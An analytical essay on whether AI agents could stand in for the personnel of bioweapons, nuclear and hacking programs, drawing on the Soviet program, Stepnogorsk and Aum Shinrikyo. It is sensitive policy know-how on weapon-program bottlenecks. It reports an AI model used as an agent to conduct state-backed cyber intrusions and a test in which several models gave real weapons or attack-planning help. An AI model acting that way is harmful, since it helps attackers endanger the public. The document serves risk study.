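# AI agents as substitutes for the personnel that weapons and hacking programs require

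## The argument from staff numbers and the terms it uses

AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, rather than answer questions. An agent can write a program, run it, read the result and choose its next step, working for hours with little supervision. Most of this work is ordinary office work and software development, but attackers have used agents to break into computer networks since 2025, and some writers expect agents to enable more people to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

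States have employed hundreds to tens of thousands of people in weapons programs and elite hacking units, with the Soviet biological weapons program at the upper end. Terrorist cells and criminal gangs have had no comparable workforce. If AI agents can do the jobs of those state employees, a handful of attackers might manage what only states have managed so far. Labor substitution is the term for an AI agent doing work that a program would otherwise need a person to do.

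Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Past programs needed large skilled staffs to produce weapons of mass destruction or to break into well-defended networks.
2. Small groups could not assemble such staffs. (A small group here means one to about ten people without a state's money, facilities or protection.)
3. AI agents can do the work of those staffs.
4. Therefore small groups can now carry out such attacks.

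### What would make each premise false

Staff numbers show how many people a program used, which may be far more than one attack requires. A government that wants a stockpile, several kinds of weapon and the means to deliver them in wartime will hire people for all of these, as well as guards and administrators. If a single attack takes a small part of that effort, premise 1 is true of the program but not of the attack. In hacking, the premise applies only to advanced, persistent intrusions, which take skilled teams and infrastructure but still cost a state little compared with its military budget. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people with very little technical knowledge already use offensive tools.

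Premise 2 would be false if small groups could buy the skill they lack. In hacking they sometimes can. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a commercial intrusion sector and hackers for hire in its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It is also possible that small groups mostly did not try. In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that ability and motive rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the discipline and training. If Amodei is right, such attacks are rare because motive is scarce as well as skill, and their rarity does not show how much each contributed.

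Premise 3 may fail if agents can do only some of a program's jobs, if they do them too unreliably, or if the companies that run the best models block the work. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) considers and rejects the objection that real intrusions take stealth and operational discipline, and that attackers may not trust a system that is costly or prone to failure. It replies that phishing kits were also unreliable at first but were still profitable at scale, and that agents can change the economics of attack without entirely replacing human attackers. This reply is good for fraud, where a few successes pay for thousands of failures, but much weaker for a group that must get one long project right. A group that cannot find half of the staff it needs also gains little when agents replace the other half.

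### Binding constraints

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a group with enough workers may lack something else. The argument also needs the assumption, usually unstated, that staff was the binding constraint. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits what a program can achieve, so that more of any other input would not help.

A workshop welds steel frames, each of which takes one ton of steel and one week of a welder's time. The workshop receives ten tons of steel a week but has only three welders, so it makes three frames a week. More steel would not raise output, because nobody is free to weld it. Seven more welders would raise output to ten frames a week, but an eighth would stand idle because steel would then be the binding constraint. With *S* tons of steel and *W* welders, weekly output is min(*S*, *W*), the smaller of the two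 numbers.

Agents are in effect a large, cheap supply of one kind of worker. They would greatly increase the output of a group that has materials and facilities and lacks only expertise. A group with no materials would still produce nothing, however many agents it ran, because *S* would be zero.

In a weapons program, skill can sometimes make up for a missing material or machine. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that AI together with 3D printing may let states make parts that export controls now keep from them. More available expertise would then loosen a material constraint as well as a staffing one. In hacking, however, AI also helps defenders harden software, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* allows that an attacker's new skill could prove insufficient against hardened targets. An intrusion may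 therefore require a larger staff in the future than it did in 2024.

For these reasons, a strong test result for an AI model does not directly show how much danger the model poses. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes this point about individuals and very small groups who might try to cause an epidemic. It argues that the implications of capability results for the actual risk remain unclear until analysts convert the results into a risk assessment and identify the premises on which experts disagree.

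### Advisers and agents

An AI adviser explains, corrects and troubleshoots while a person does the work, whereas an AI agent does the work itself. Amodei's worry about biology concerns AI as an adviser. The essay compares the AI to technical support that guides an untrained person through a complicated process over weeks or months. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) makes the same distinction between adviser and agent. It reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model "not just as an advisor" but to carry out the intrusions. By October 2026 the business press was also reporting the change. Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters".

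The argument from staff numbers concerns AI agents, because an AI that only gives advice doesn't add workers. A hypothetical program that requires 200 person-years of work would take five people 40 years. An AI adviser that doubled their speed would cut this to 20 years, which is still too long. If agents instantly did everything a computer can do, say 150 of the 200 person-years, the five people would still need ten years to do the remaining 50. To finish in one year, they would need agents to do 195 of the 200. So even very capable agents are not enough for a small group if people must do a modest share of the work by hand. That share may be close to zero in hacking, but it may be large in a program that must produce and handle physical material.

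Researchers usually measure the effect of AI as uplift, the increase in an attacker's ability compared with the same attacker without AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that in practice this requires two comparable groups of people, one with AI assistance and one with conventional sources and tools. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements pointed to substantial uplift in several areas relevant to biological weapons, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. Such a ratio means little without the starting probability, since tripling a chance of one in a thousand gives three in a thousand. It also measures the effect of advice to a person, not how many people an agent could replace.

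### The feasibility claim and the cost claim

People who agree that agents can replace skilled staff still disagree about who gains from this labor substitution. Some make the feasibility claim, that it lets small groups carry out attacks they could not before. Others make the cost claim, that it only makes attacks cheaper, faster or more frequent for actors already capable of them.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), written well before agents could do much of the work in weapons and hacking programs, calls an AI system efficient if it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a human could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it complete many more instances of the task. As efficient systems spread, more actors can carry out a given attack, while scalable systems let those who already could do so attack far more often. The paper's example is spear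 phishing, in which the attacker writes a deceptive message for one victim. This takes skilled labor because somebody has to choose the victim, research the victim's contacts and write something plausible. Automating the research would let new attackers do this, even ones who do not speak the victim's language, and would let existing attackers target many more people.

Anthropic made the feasibility claim for hacking in its November 2025 account of an attack campaign. It wrote that agents can do "the work of entire teams of experienced hackers" and that groups with less experience and fewer resources can now potentially mount large attacks of the same nature. The claim about weaker groups was a forecast, since the attacker in that case had state backing and the campaign is an example of an able actor working faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and applies the feasibility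 claim to terrorism in general, expecting AI to open up large-scale attacks "previously limited to nation-states".

In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC came closer to the cost claim. It expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors". It judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely in that period and expected skilled people to remain involved. But it also expected AI tools to reach a wider range of state and non-state actors and to help novices, from a low base. The agency has since used stronger language, titling a December 2026 post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. A step change in capability could favor newcomers or established attackers, so the phrase is consistent with either claim.

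News reports often conflate the feasibility claim with the cost claim. The headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, makes the feasibility claim. The article's summary reports that criminal and state-sponsored adversaries increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks, which would be just as likely under the cost claim. Telling the claims apart requires knowing what the attackers could do before they used AI. The claims can also overlap, since a low enough price can bring an attack within a poor group's reach. OpenAI's "net new" criterion for AI-enabled harm covers this case because it mentions cost alongside scale and actor.

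### Who makes the argument

The argument has a forerunner in a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups, with no need for large facilities or rare raw materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," Joy wrote, in a passage that a University of Washington course page reproduces. Amodei discusses the same essay, including its remark that biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to require large-scale activities. Joy's warning was about knowledge, and the newer argument adds that AI can also supply the labor.

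The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* applies this argument to several types of weapon. It singles out weapons whose cost comes mainly from expertise and only secondarily from materials, because AI labor could supply the expertise. Hacking tools fit this description almost perfectly. The essay argues that biological weapons also fit well, because non-state groups could afford the remaining costs of a laboratory and a starting agent. Regulators control key ingredients of chemical weapons, though the essay predicts that AI will weaken that control. Nuclear weapons fit badly because enrichment and large-scale manufacturing would still be expensive even if expertise were free. The essay adds that the price of capable AI will keep falling, so the means of mass destruction will spread unless governments intervene.

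The most useful part of the essay is its sorting of weapons by their binding constraint. Its historical evidence supports the argument less well. The essay relies mainly on the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with al-Qaeda as a second case, and argues that both had resources but failed because they poorly understood the weapons they were working on. A group in that position might need one good adviser rather than a hundred workers, but the essay uses "AI labor" and "technical assistance" interchangeably.

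Allison and Herzog make a nuclear version of the argument. They write that AI-generated expertise may soon replace the skilled personnel that designing and concealing a bomb has required, and that in the worst case advanced systems may rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. But they are writing about states, which can have industrial plants and territory to put them on. They also say that the difficulty of acquiring fissile material is a main reason monitoring has worked so far. Their argument therefore gives little support to the idea that a small group could acquire nuclear weapons.

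*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) gives the most careful statement of the argument. Its general thesis is that civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside the great-power rivalry are a more serious source of catastrophic risk than researchers have assumed. One route is terrorism, where the paper divides expected harm into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of a successful attack. It argues that planning help from AI raises the first two but leaves an "execution gap", because attackers must still acquire materials, build something and deploy it undetected. This gap is why decades of freely available bomb-making manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks.

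Kempkey and colleagues write that agents could be "beginning to bridge the execution gap itself". They cite laboratory systems that design chemistry experiments and run them with robotic equipment, and hacking agents that find flaws and carry out intrusions with minimal human intervention. By chaining tasks from end to end, such systems could remove the handoffs between specialists and the "human bottlenecks" that limit how complex an attack can be. Kempkey and colleagues add that agents cannot on their own get past chemical purchase screening or robust physical security, or place a device inside a guarded building. They find that AI has so far amplified existing patterns of terrorism and has not enabled catastrophic new ones. They rate more severe attacks as unlikely in the near term and as a realistic possibility later, provided that non-state groups obtain capable enough systems.

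Much of the remaining disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, skill gained by practice that its holder cannot fully put into words. Allison and Herzog expect AI to make the lack of it less of a barrier, by guiding less experienced people through the practical "how" of design and fabrication. Amodei similarly expects step-by-step debugging to substitute for know-how that no search engine provides. Kempkey and colleagues are more doubtful about fighting. They hold that people learn things in war zones that access to AI tools does not provide, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions and evade countermeasures. If they are right, some of a program's staff are much harder to replace than others, and the total number of staff does not show which ones.

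## The Soviet biological weapons program and its tens of thousands of staff

The Soviet Union developed biological weapons from 1928 until at least 1992. The program was still modest at the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee approved an expansion that *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes as massive. A few months later the government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but violated it from the day it took effect in 1975. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization founded in 1973. Many of its facilities also made medicines and veterinary products, which hid their military purpose.

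The Soviet program was the longest and largest of its kind, according to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of it. It is therefore the best historical case for the premise that biological weapons need large skilled staffs.

### Estimates of the total

Most estimates of the program's staff lie between 60,000 and 70,000 people. The best-placed witness is Ken Alibek, who was first deputy director of Biopreparat until he defected in 1992. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told the US Congress that over 60,000 people worked on biological weapons in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that he was personally responsible for about 32,000 employees. Tucker (1999), in *Bioweapons from Russia*, relied on Alibek for a total of about 70,000. Luongo, Averre and colleagues (2004), in *Building a Forward Line of Defense*, report that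 specialists generally agree on 60,000 to 65,000, and Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, gives about 65,000.

| Estimate | Whole program | Biopreparat | Ministry of Defense | Ministry of Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibek | over 60,000 | about 32,000 | no figure | no figure |
| Tucker | about 70,000 | about 40,000 | about 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Luongo and colleagues | 60,000 to 65,000 | about 40,000 | about 15,000 | about 10,000 |
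| Smithson | about 65,000 | about 30,000 | about 15,000 | about 10,000 |

The estimates differ partly because Tucker counts everyone Biopreparat employed, whereas Smithson counts only those who took part in the weapons program. Smithson's component figures add up to 55,000 of the 65,000 total, which leaves about 10,000 people for the Academy of Sciences, the Ministry of Health and other bodies. It is also unclear whether the 65,000 includes support staff, because Smithson describes them as scientists, engineers and technicians, but the reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly describes them as scientists, engineers and support staff. The Federation of American Scientists gives a much lower peak of 25,000 to 32,000, but for a network of 20 to 30 sites, whereas Leitenberg and Smithson count 40 to 50 facilities.

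The higher estimates agree partly because they share sources. Luongo and colleagues took their Defense Ministry figure from an interview that Tucker conducted with Alibek, and they trace the 65,000 to an anonymous government official. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that nobody has produced better estimates because Russia still keeps the program's documents secret, and the officers who ran it have never spoken about it except to deny it. Almost everything outsiders know comes from former Biopreparat employees, and even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. The Biopreparat numbers are therefore the most reliable, and the Defense Ministry's 15,000 is little more than an informed guess by former Biopreparat employees.

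### What the staff did

These figures group people by ministry and give little information about their jobs. The most useful exception comes from Tucker, who reports that about 9,000 of Biopreparat's 40,000 employees, a little under a quarter, were scientists and engineers. If the same share held across all 65,000 people, the program had about 15,000 scientists and engineers. Tucker adds that people with doctorates were a minority, but that technicians also acquired sensitive knowledge.

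The sources name the organizations that did other kinds of work but don't give their staff numbers. Standby plants were responsible for production, and Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight of them. The Defense Ministry tested weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. According to Smithson, one KGB directorate guarded the entire complex and constantly spied on its workers, the Ministry of Trade secretly bought equipment and animals, and the Ministry of Justice had special courts, judges and lawyers for the program's legal affairs.

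After the Soviet collapse, Western governments wanted to know which of these people a hostile state might hire, so the resulting estimates counted people by skill rather than employment. Luongo and colleagues cite recent figures of 5,000 to 10,000 scientists with skills relevant to weapons. Glenn Schweitzer, who ran a center in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, thought about 25,000 people posed a real risk. Alibek said that roughly 100 scientists could create a biological weapon from beginning to end. These estimates range so widely because they use different criteria, and a person can be useful to a weapons program without being able to run one.

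### How much of it served a war

The program was large because of the war that Soviet generals were planning for. Leitenberg writes that the standby plants were meant to be able to start making thousands of tons of material for a major war with the United States within a year of an order. Alibek testified that the stockpile already held hundreds of tons. The military also wanted spray systems and bomblets that its bombers could carry. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they expected the weapons to be used against survivors of a nuclear exchange, ports and airfields behind enemy lines, or China, whose population the Soviet army could not match.

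Many of the Soviet program's staff did work that is not part of a terrorist attack. The Agriculture Ministry's 10,000 employees studied diseases of crops and livestock, work that would be irrelevant to an attack on people. Another large group tried to make weapons that could defeat an enemy's vaccines and antibiotics. According to the Federation of American Scientists, roughly half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes.

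The program's own history also suggests that it needed far fewer than 65,000 people to make weapons. Zilinskas lists nine disease agents and toxins that it had turned into weapons before the expansion of the 1970s, with what he calls a "relatively modest cadre". By 1990, after two decades of growth and the addition of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union had proof-tested 13 agents and their delivery systems. The extra staff added production capacity and made the weapons more sophisticated. But even the early program had a state's backing, institutes, test sites and decades to learn, so it doesn't show that ten people could have done the same.

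The number of people an attacker needs also depends on the intended harm. Alibek (2000) told Congress that a person with a strong background in microbiology could make a crude weapon that would harm a few people and cause panic, but that "sophisticated weapons require sophisticated knowledge". On this view, the number of staff matters less than the knowledge some of them have.

### Stepnogorsk

The most detailed evidence about the value of that knowledge comes from Stepnogorsk, a plant in Kazakhstan. It took over anthrax production from a military institute in Sverdlovsk, Russia, after an accidental release there in 1979 killed dozens of people. The plant is a central example for Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. She summarizes the case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and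 Biological Weapons Policy* (2026) and adds detail in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

The Russian designers of the weapon sent Stepnogorsk 400 pages of documents and a sample. The plant's staff tried to produce the weapon for two years and failed, then asked the designers to come and work alongside them. Even with their help, the plant needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to its equipment, its staff's knowledge and local conditions, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that a plant assigned to produce the Soviet smallpox weapon also failed until the weapon's designers came to help.

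Stepnogorsk had state funding, an industrial plant and trained employees, but it failed for two years because it lacked the experience of a few people in another city. A thousand more employees of the same kind would not have ended the failure, which counts against an argument that starts from the size of the workforce. The case also counts against the idea that good written instructions are enough, since professionals who had them could not make them work.

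But the case is a poor measure of how long a small group would take. NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*, a profile of the plant, describes a transfer of core specialists and equipment from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987, which sounds more like moving a team than receiving visitors. By 1988 the plant had developed the deadliest anthrax agent in the Soviet Union, so some of the five years went into improving the weapon rather than copying it. The plant also had the capacity to make 300 tons in ten months, although it never went into full production. Some of its problems may have been those of any factory working at that scale.

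Other evidence from the same interviews supports this. Vector, a virology institute founded in Siberia in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists, including a famous smallpox expert as its director. They still needed about five years to learn weapons work, with training from experienced weapons scientists from another institute. American veterans of the US program told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough about their agents. These are recollections, and they concern weapons that had to meet military requirements. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel also studied a former production facility in Kazakhstan and concluded that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to produce a militarily useful weapon. However, Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley worked together on the interviews,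 so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Personal, communal and organizational knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains these delays with a theory of tacit knowledge. Some of this knowledge is personal. A scientist builds it up over years of practice and may not be aware of it, and colleagues acquire it by working beside that scientist for months. In the Hear This Idea interview, she describes a researcher from Belgium who spent a year in a New York laboratory learning one step of a virology experiment. The researcher eventually succeeded there but could not repeat the result at home, perhaps because the water was different.

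Communal knowledge is know-how that no member of a team has in full and that the team loses when its members are separated. Each member knows whom to ask, which of a colleague's results to trust and how one stage of the work affects the next, knowledge that is of little use to someone working alone. An organization also has knowledge in its routines and habits of reasoning, and in arrangements that affect how well people learn from one another, if at all.

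Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account implies that twelve agents could not replace a successful team of twelve people even if each agent did one member's job equally well, because part of what made the team succeed did not belong to any of the twelve jobs. The agents would have to build up that part themselves, as a new human team would.

After 1991, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their institutes so that they would not go to Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first agreed with this policy but later decided that it suited only some institutes, because where the important knowledge was communal, paying people to stay kept dangerous teams intact. She thought letting those teams disperse would have been safer.

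Her theory is hard to reconcile with Alibek's estimate that 100 people could each make a weapon from start to finish. Neither side has tested its view, but one of her interviews suggests why experts might overestimate what one person can do. A Russian weapons scientist told her that terrorists could of course make an anthrax weapon. When she asked the scientist to go through the work stage by stage, each stage brought to mind something else the terrorists would have to know. The scientist finally concluded that they would need a team and that the task was not so simple.

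### Whether agents could supply this knowledge

Unlike the 400 pages sent to Stepnogorsk, agents can troubleshoot continuously, proposing a new explanation after every failure, and can hold all of a project's records at once. If Amodei is right that step-by-step debugging can substitute for know-how, a team with agents might have solved the plant's problems much sooner.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2026 article partly answers this reply. She disputes the "de-skilling" narrative, the claim that a new technology removes the need for expertise. Analysts have made this claim about successive innovations since the 1980s, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and she thinks they are repeating the mistake with AI. She argues that AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors that a novice would not notice. Even perfect instructions would provide only explicit information,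 not laboratory skill. She also criticizes analysts for studying only the design of a biological agent, when a program can fail at any later stage and each stage requires different skills.

The argument from errors will weaken as AI improves. In the podcast interview, the host asked whether AI could learn tacit knowledge from the detailed laboratory notebooks scientists now put online. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that ChatGPT had invented quotations and even congressional testimony for a nuclear expert. That was a fair complaint about early chatbots, but it does not show that a more accurate system could not learn from notebooks. The comparison with CRISPR is also imperfect, because CRISPR helps with one kind of task, whereas people hope that agents will work on all stages of a project and keep track of how the stages fit together.

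Agents would help most with the organizational problem. Smithson writes that Soviet scientists had orders not to talk to colleagues in neighboring laboratories, and that few of them knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute. A scientist might never learn that someone down the corridor had solved the same problem. An agent with access to every record could find the solution in seconds, and the program would not lose the agent's knowledge as it does when an employee leaves. This advantage would be much smaller for a group of five than for a program with 65,000 employees, because five people can all talk to each other.

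An agent with all of the records would still lack what nobody wrote down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from laser physics, in which Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire so good that Western colleagues suspected them of lying. After the Soviet collapse, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed how they had done it. They had greased a thread with oil from their own skin, while the British used animal fat. The trick fits into one sentence, so an agent could have passed it on if anyone had written it down. Yet even after seeing it work, the British needed about a year to match the results. Better records would therefore capture some tacit knowledge but would not replace practice.

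The three years of adaptation at Stepnogorsk are harder to shorten, because they consisted largely of experiments. If a process takes 30 trials to get right and each trial takes five weeks, the work lasts 150 weeks, or nearly three years. An AI that was brilliant at troubleshooting might halve the number of trials and cut the work to 75 weeks, but each trial would still take five weeks. It would also depend on the people at the bench to carry out each trial properly and report what they saw. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments, but denies that it removes the need for hands-on work. How much AI helps non-experts has to be measured in laboratory trials, because it can't be inferred from Soviet history.

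### The staff that supports the labor premise

Most of the 65,000 people did work that a small group would not need. The program's scale required the production plants, the tonnage, the bomber weapons and the research on crops and livestock. KGB guards, special courts and civilian products that served as cover were there to keep it secret. Secrecy also wasted the scientists' labor, since people who cannot consult one another solve the same problem twice. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that in covert programs generally, the measures that prevent detection make it harder to produce knowledge.

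Other staff were there because of Soviet politics. From the 1930s to 1964, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppressed genetics with the support of Stalin and then Khrushchev, which left Soviet biologists far behind the West. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov later persuaded the leadership to fund modern biology by presenting it as a source of weapons. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a route to power and research money. Some of the program's researchers were therefore repairing Lysenko's damage to Soviet science, which no terrorist group would need to do.

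An estimated 5,000 to 10,000 scientists had skills relevant to weapons, but they were not all working on the same thing. The Soviet Union had proof-tested 13 disease agents, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that experience with one agent is of little help with another. Dividing the scientists evenly among these agents gives roughly 400 to 800 for each. This is a crude average for weapons meant for a superpower's army, and it ignores people who worked on several agents or on none that became a weapon. It is still a more sensible starting point for the labor premise than 65,000, though it is far more than ten.

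Tucker reports that when money ran out in the 1990s, some institute directors dismissed junior scientists and technicians to keep their top talent. The research center at Obolensk, near Moscow, lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996 but only 28 percent of its scientists with doctorates. Among the Soviet staff, these experienced specialists are the best evidence for the labor premise. They are also difficult for AI agents to replace, because much of what they knew was never in the documents.

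## Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters: what few people achieved

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to make biological and chemical weapons between 1990 and 1995. On March 20, 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. No other non-state group is known to have had such an extensive biological weapons program, so the cult's record is the best evidence of what determined people can do without a state's support.

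The most detailed account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It relies on interviews with former leaders, some of them on death row, and on their letters. The head of the biological program did not talk to the researchers, so the report's account of that program comes mainly from the cult's doctor and other members.

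### Staff, money and time

The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, as Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, but only about a dozen insiders carried out its attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, often without knowing the facilities' purpose. About 100 people built and ran the chemical plant.

Danzig and colleagues describe the training of the six leaders who directed the cult's scientific work. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and worked in research at a steel company. Fumihiro Joyu was a telecommunications engineer who had left Japan's space agency after a month, and Kiyohide Hayakawa had designed golf courses and housing estates. Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor with about a year of hospital experience. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological program, had done graduate research on viruses, and Masami Tsuchiya, who first made the cult's sarin, had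 a master's degree in chemistry. So the biological and chemical programs each had one leader with closely related training, though Endo had studied viruses and the cult was working with bacteria.

Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), says the cult had hundreds of millions of dollars in donations available, and Bleek says it was willing to spend millions on unconventional weapons. It spent about $7 million on Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which its leader, Shoko Asahara, received 1,783 votes. After he lost, Asahara ordered the cult's first biological weapon.

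The effort lasted about five years, with long interruptions. The cult worked on botulinum toxin in 1990, largely abandoned biological weapons for the next two years, and then worked on anthrax. Its chemical program overlapped with this second attempt and gradually replaced it.

### What the attacks achieved

As far as anyone knows, Aum's biological attacks harmed nobody. In 1990 members sprayed what they thought was botulinum toxin near targets that included two US naval bases and the Japanese parliament, and nobody noticed. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, an article on an earlier cult, counts ten failed biological attempts by Aum. Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that any such number depends on definitions. The 1990 sprayings could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series or, because the liquid turned out not to be a weapon, as none.

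The cult's chemical program killed 20 people and made thousands ill in sarin attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in Tokyo in 1995, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Most of its other chemical attacks failed. Asahara wanted to hasten the end of the world and ordered a plant that would make two tons of sarin a day, but the plant never produced any. All of the sarin came from laboratory work, so the plant contributed nothing to the attacks, even though it had more workers than any other part of the program.

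Danzig and colleagues think, however, that the subway attack would have been deadlier if Aum Shinrikyo had not destroyed its purer sarin some months earlier for fear of discovery. Nakagawa believed the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years.

### Missing expertise

Danzig and colleagues found that Aum had little trouble getting money, information or materials, but was limited by its supply of trusted people with practical skill. Endo understood bacteria mainly in theory. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when CNAS presented the study. A suitably trained chemist, by contrast, could follow a recipe. On this view, biological weapons require more tacit knowledge than chemical ones, which would explain why Tsuchiya got further than Endo.

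*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites scholars who reject this contrast because they find tacit knowledge in all scientific work, and even in using a bread machine that comes with a manual. Aum's chemical program partly supports their view, since the cult had a recipe that worked in the laboratory but could not make it work in a production plant.

An AI agent could have supplied much of the theory that Endo lacked. It could also have told the leaders that their supposed botulinum toxin did not work. The cult did not give up on the material even after a member fell into a vat of it, nearly drowned and showed no sign of poisoning. A competent adviser would have recognized the failure at once. But the agent could not have given Endo practice at the bench, and correcting the failure would have been harder than recognizing it.

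*AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts that with more technical assistance the cult's weapons would have been "many orders of magnitude more lethal". Bleek's analysis makes this doubtful for the biological program. Bleek calls its failure "over determined", meaning that if the cult had solved one problem, another would probably have stopped it. If an attack has four hurdles and a group has a one-in-five chance of clearing each, its chance of clearing all four is about one in 600. An adviser who removed one hurdle would raise this to one in 125. An agent that doubled the group's chance at every hurdle would raise it to about one in 40, but it would have to help as much with the physical hurdles as with the intellectual ones.

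### Missing hands

Aum had plenty of unskilled workers but lacked people who could do industrial work well. Members built the chemical plant in a hurry, and the poor workmanship caused leaks. A serious accident followed in July 1994, and the plant shut down that December.

Agents could have drawn up plans, checked them for mistakes and warned that the schedule was unsafe, but they could not have built the plant or operated its equipment. The cult would still have needed most of its 100 plant workers, who were religious converts rather than experienced plant operators. Better instructions would have prevented some of the workers' errors without replacing the workers.

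### Bad management

Aum organized itself like a government, with ministries and strict ranks, and rank depended largely on religious standing. Endo kept control of the biological program despite its failures because of his high rank, which he owed more to religious and fundraising achievements than to his biology. Tsuchiya had little power. By his own account, Murai reprimanded him for objecting in 1994 to a production method that Nakagawa favored.

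Asahara made this worse by demanding attacks at short notice, and the leaders exaggerated their progress to please him. They were also easily distracted. Bleek reports that members visited an archive in Serbia to look for notes on earthquake machines and bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium.

An agent could have kept honest records of what worked, but it is doubtful that this would have helped. Tsuchiya, a chemist in the cult, already gave expert advice, and his superiors overruled him. An agent would have had even less standing than he did, unless Asahara had chosen to trust it. Five people working with agents, however, would have no ministries and probably less rivalry over rank. Some of Aum's management problems came from its size, so a small group might avoid them even if its agents were no better than Aum's scientists.

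### Secrecy

Aum could not advertise for a bacteriologist as a government can. It chose whichever trusted member seemed best suited to the job, so a virologist ran its bacterial program. It also built equipment it could have bought. When the attacks failed, Endo blamed the sprayers and others blamed the bacteria, and nobody could ask an outside expert who was right. Joyu tried and failed to recruit Russian engineers with experience of sarin production.

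An agent could have provided a confidential outside opinion more easily than anything else Aum lacked. The leaders could have drawn on several specialties without having to trust another person. This depends on whether the agent would help and whether the company running it would notice. Bergen cites a July 2026 test in which the organization Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. The test did not assess whether anyone could have acted on the answers, but it suggests that models' refusals are not a dependable replacement for the obstacle of having to recruit experts.

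Danzig and colleagues add that secrecy hampers terrorists less when they have government support, because governments have larger workforces and can more easily bring in outside experts. Agents would therefore be most useful to groups without state support, provided they already have somewhere to work.

### Police pressure

The Japanese police were slow to act against Aum, even after members murdered a lawyer who had criticized it, along with his wife and infant son. Yet the little pressure they applied was very disruptive. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about.

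In June and July 1993, residents of Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, complained about a foul smell from Aum Shinrikyo's headquarters, where the cult was trying to spread anthrax. According to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, members refused to let officials inside, and the officials found no obvious health risk. The cult nevertheless stopped the release and took the equipment apart. In 1995 the prospect of a raid led it to attack the subway before it was ready.

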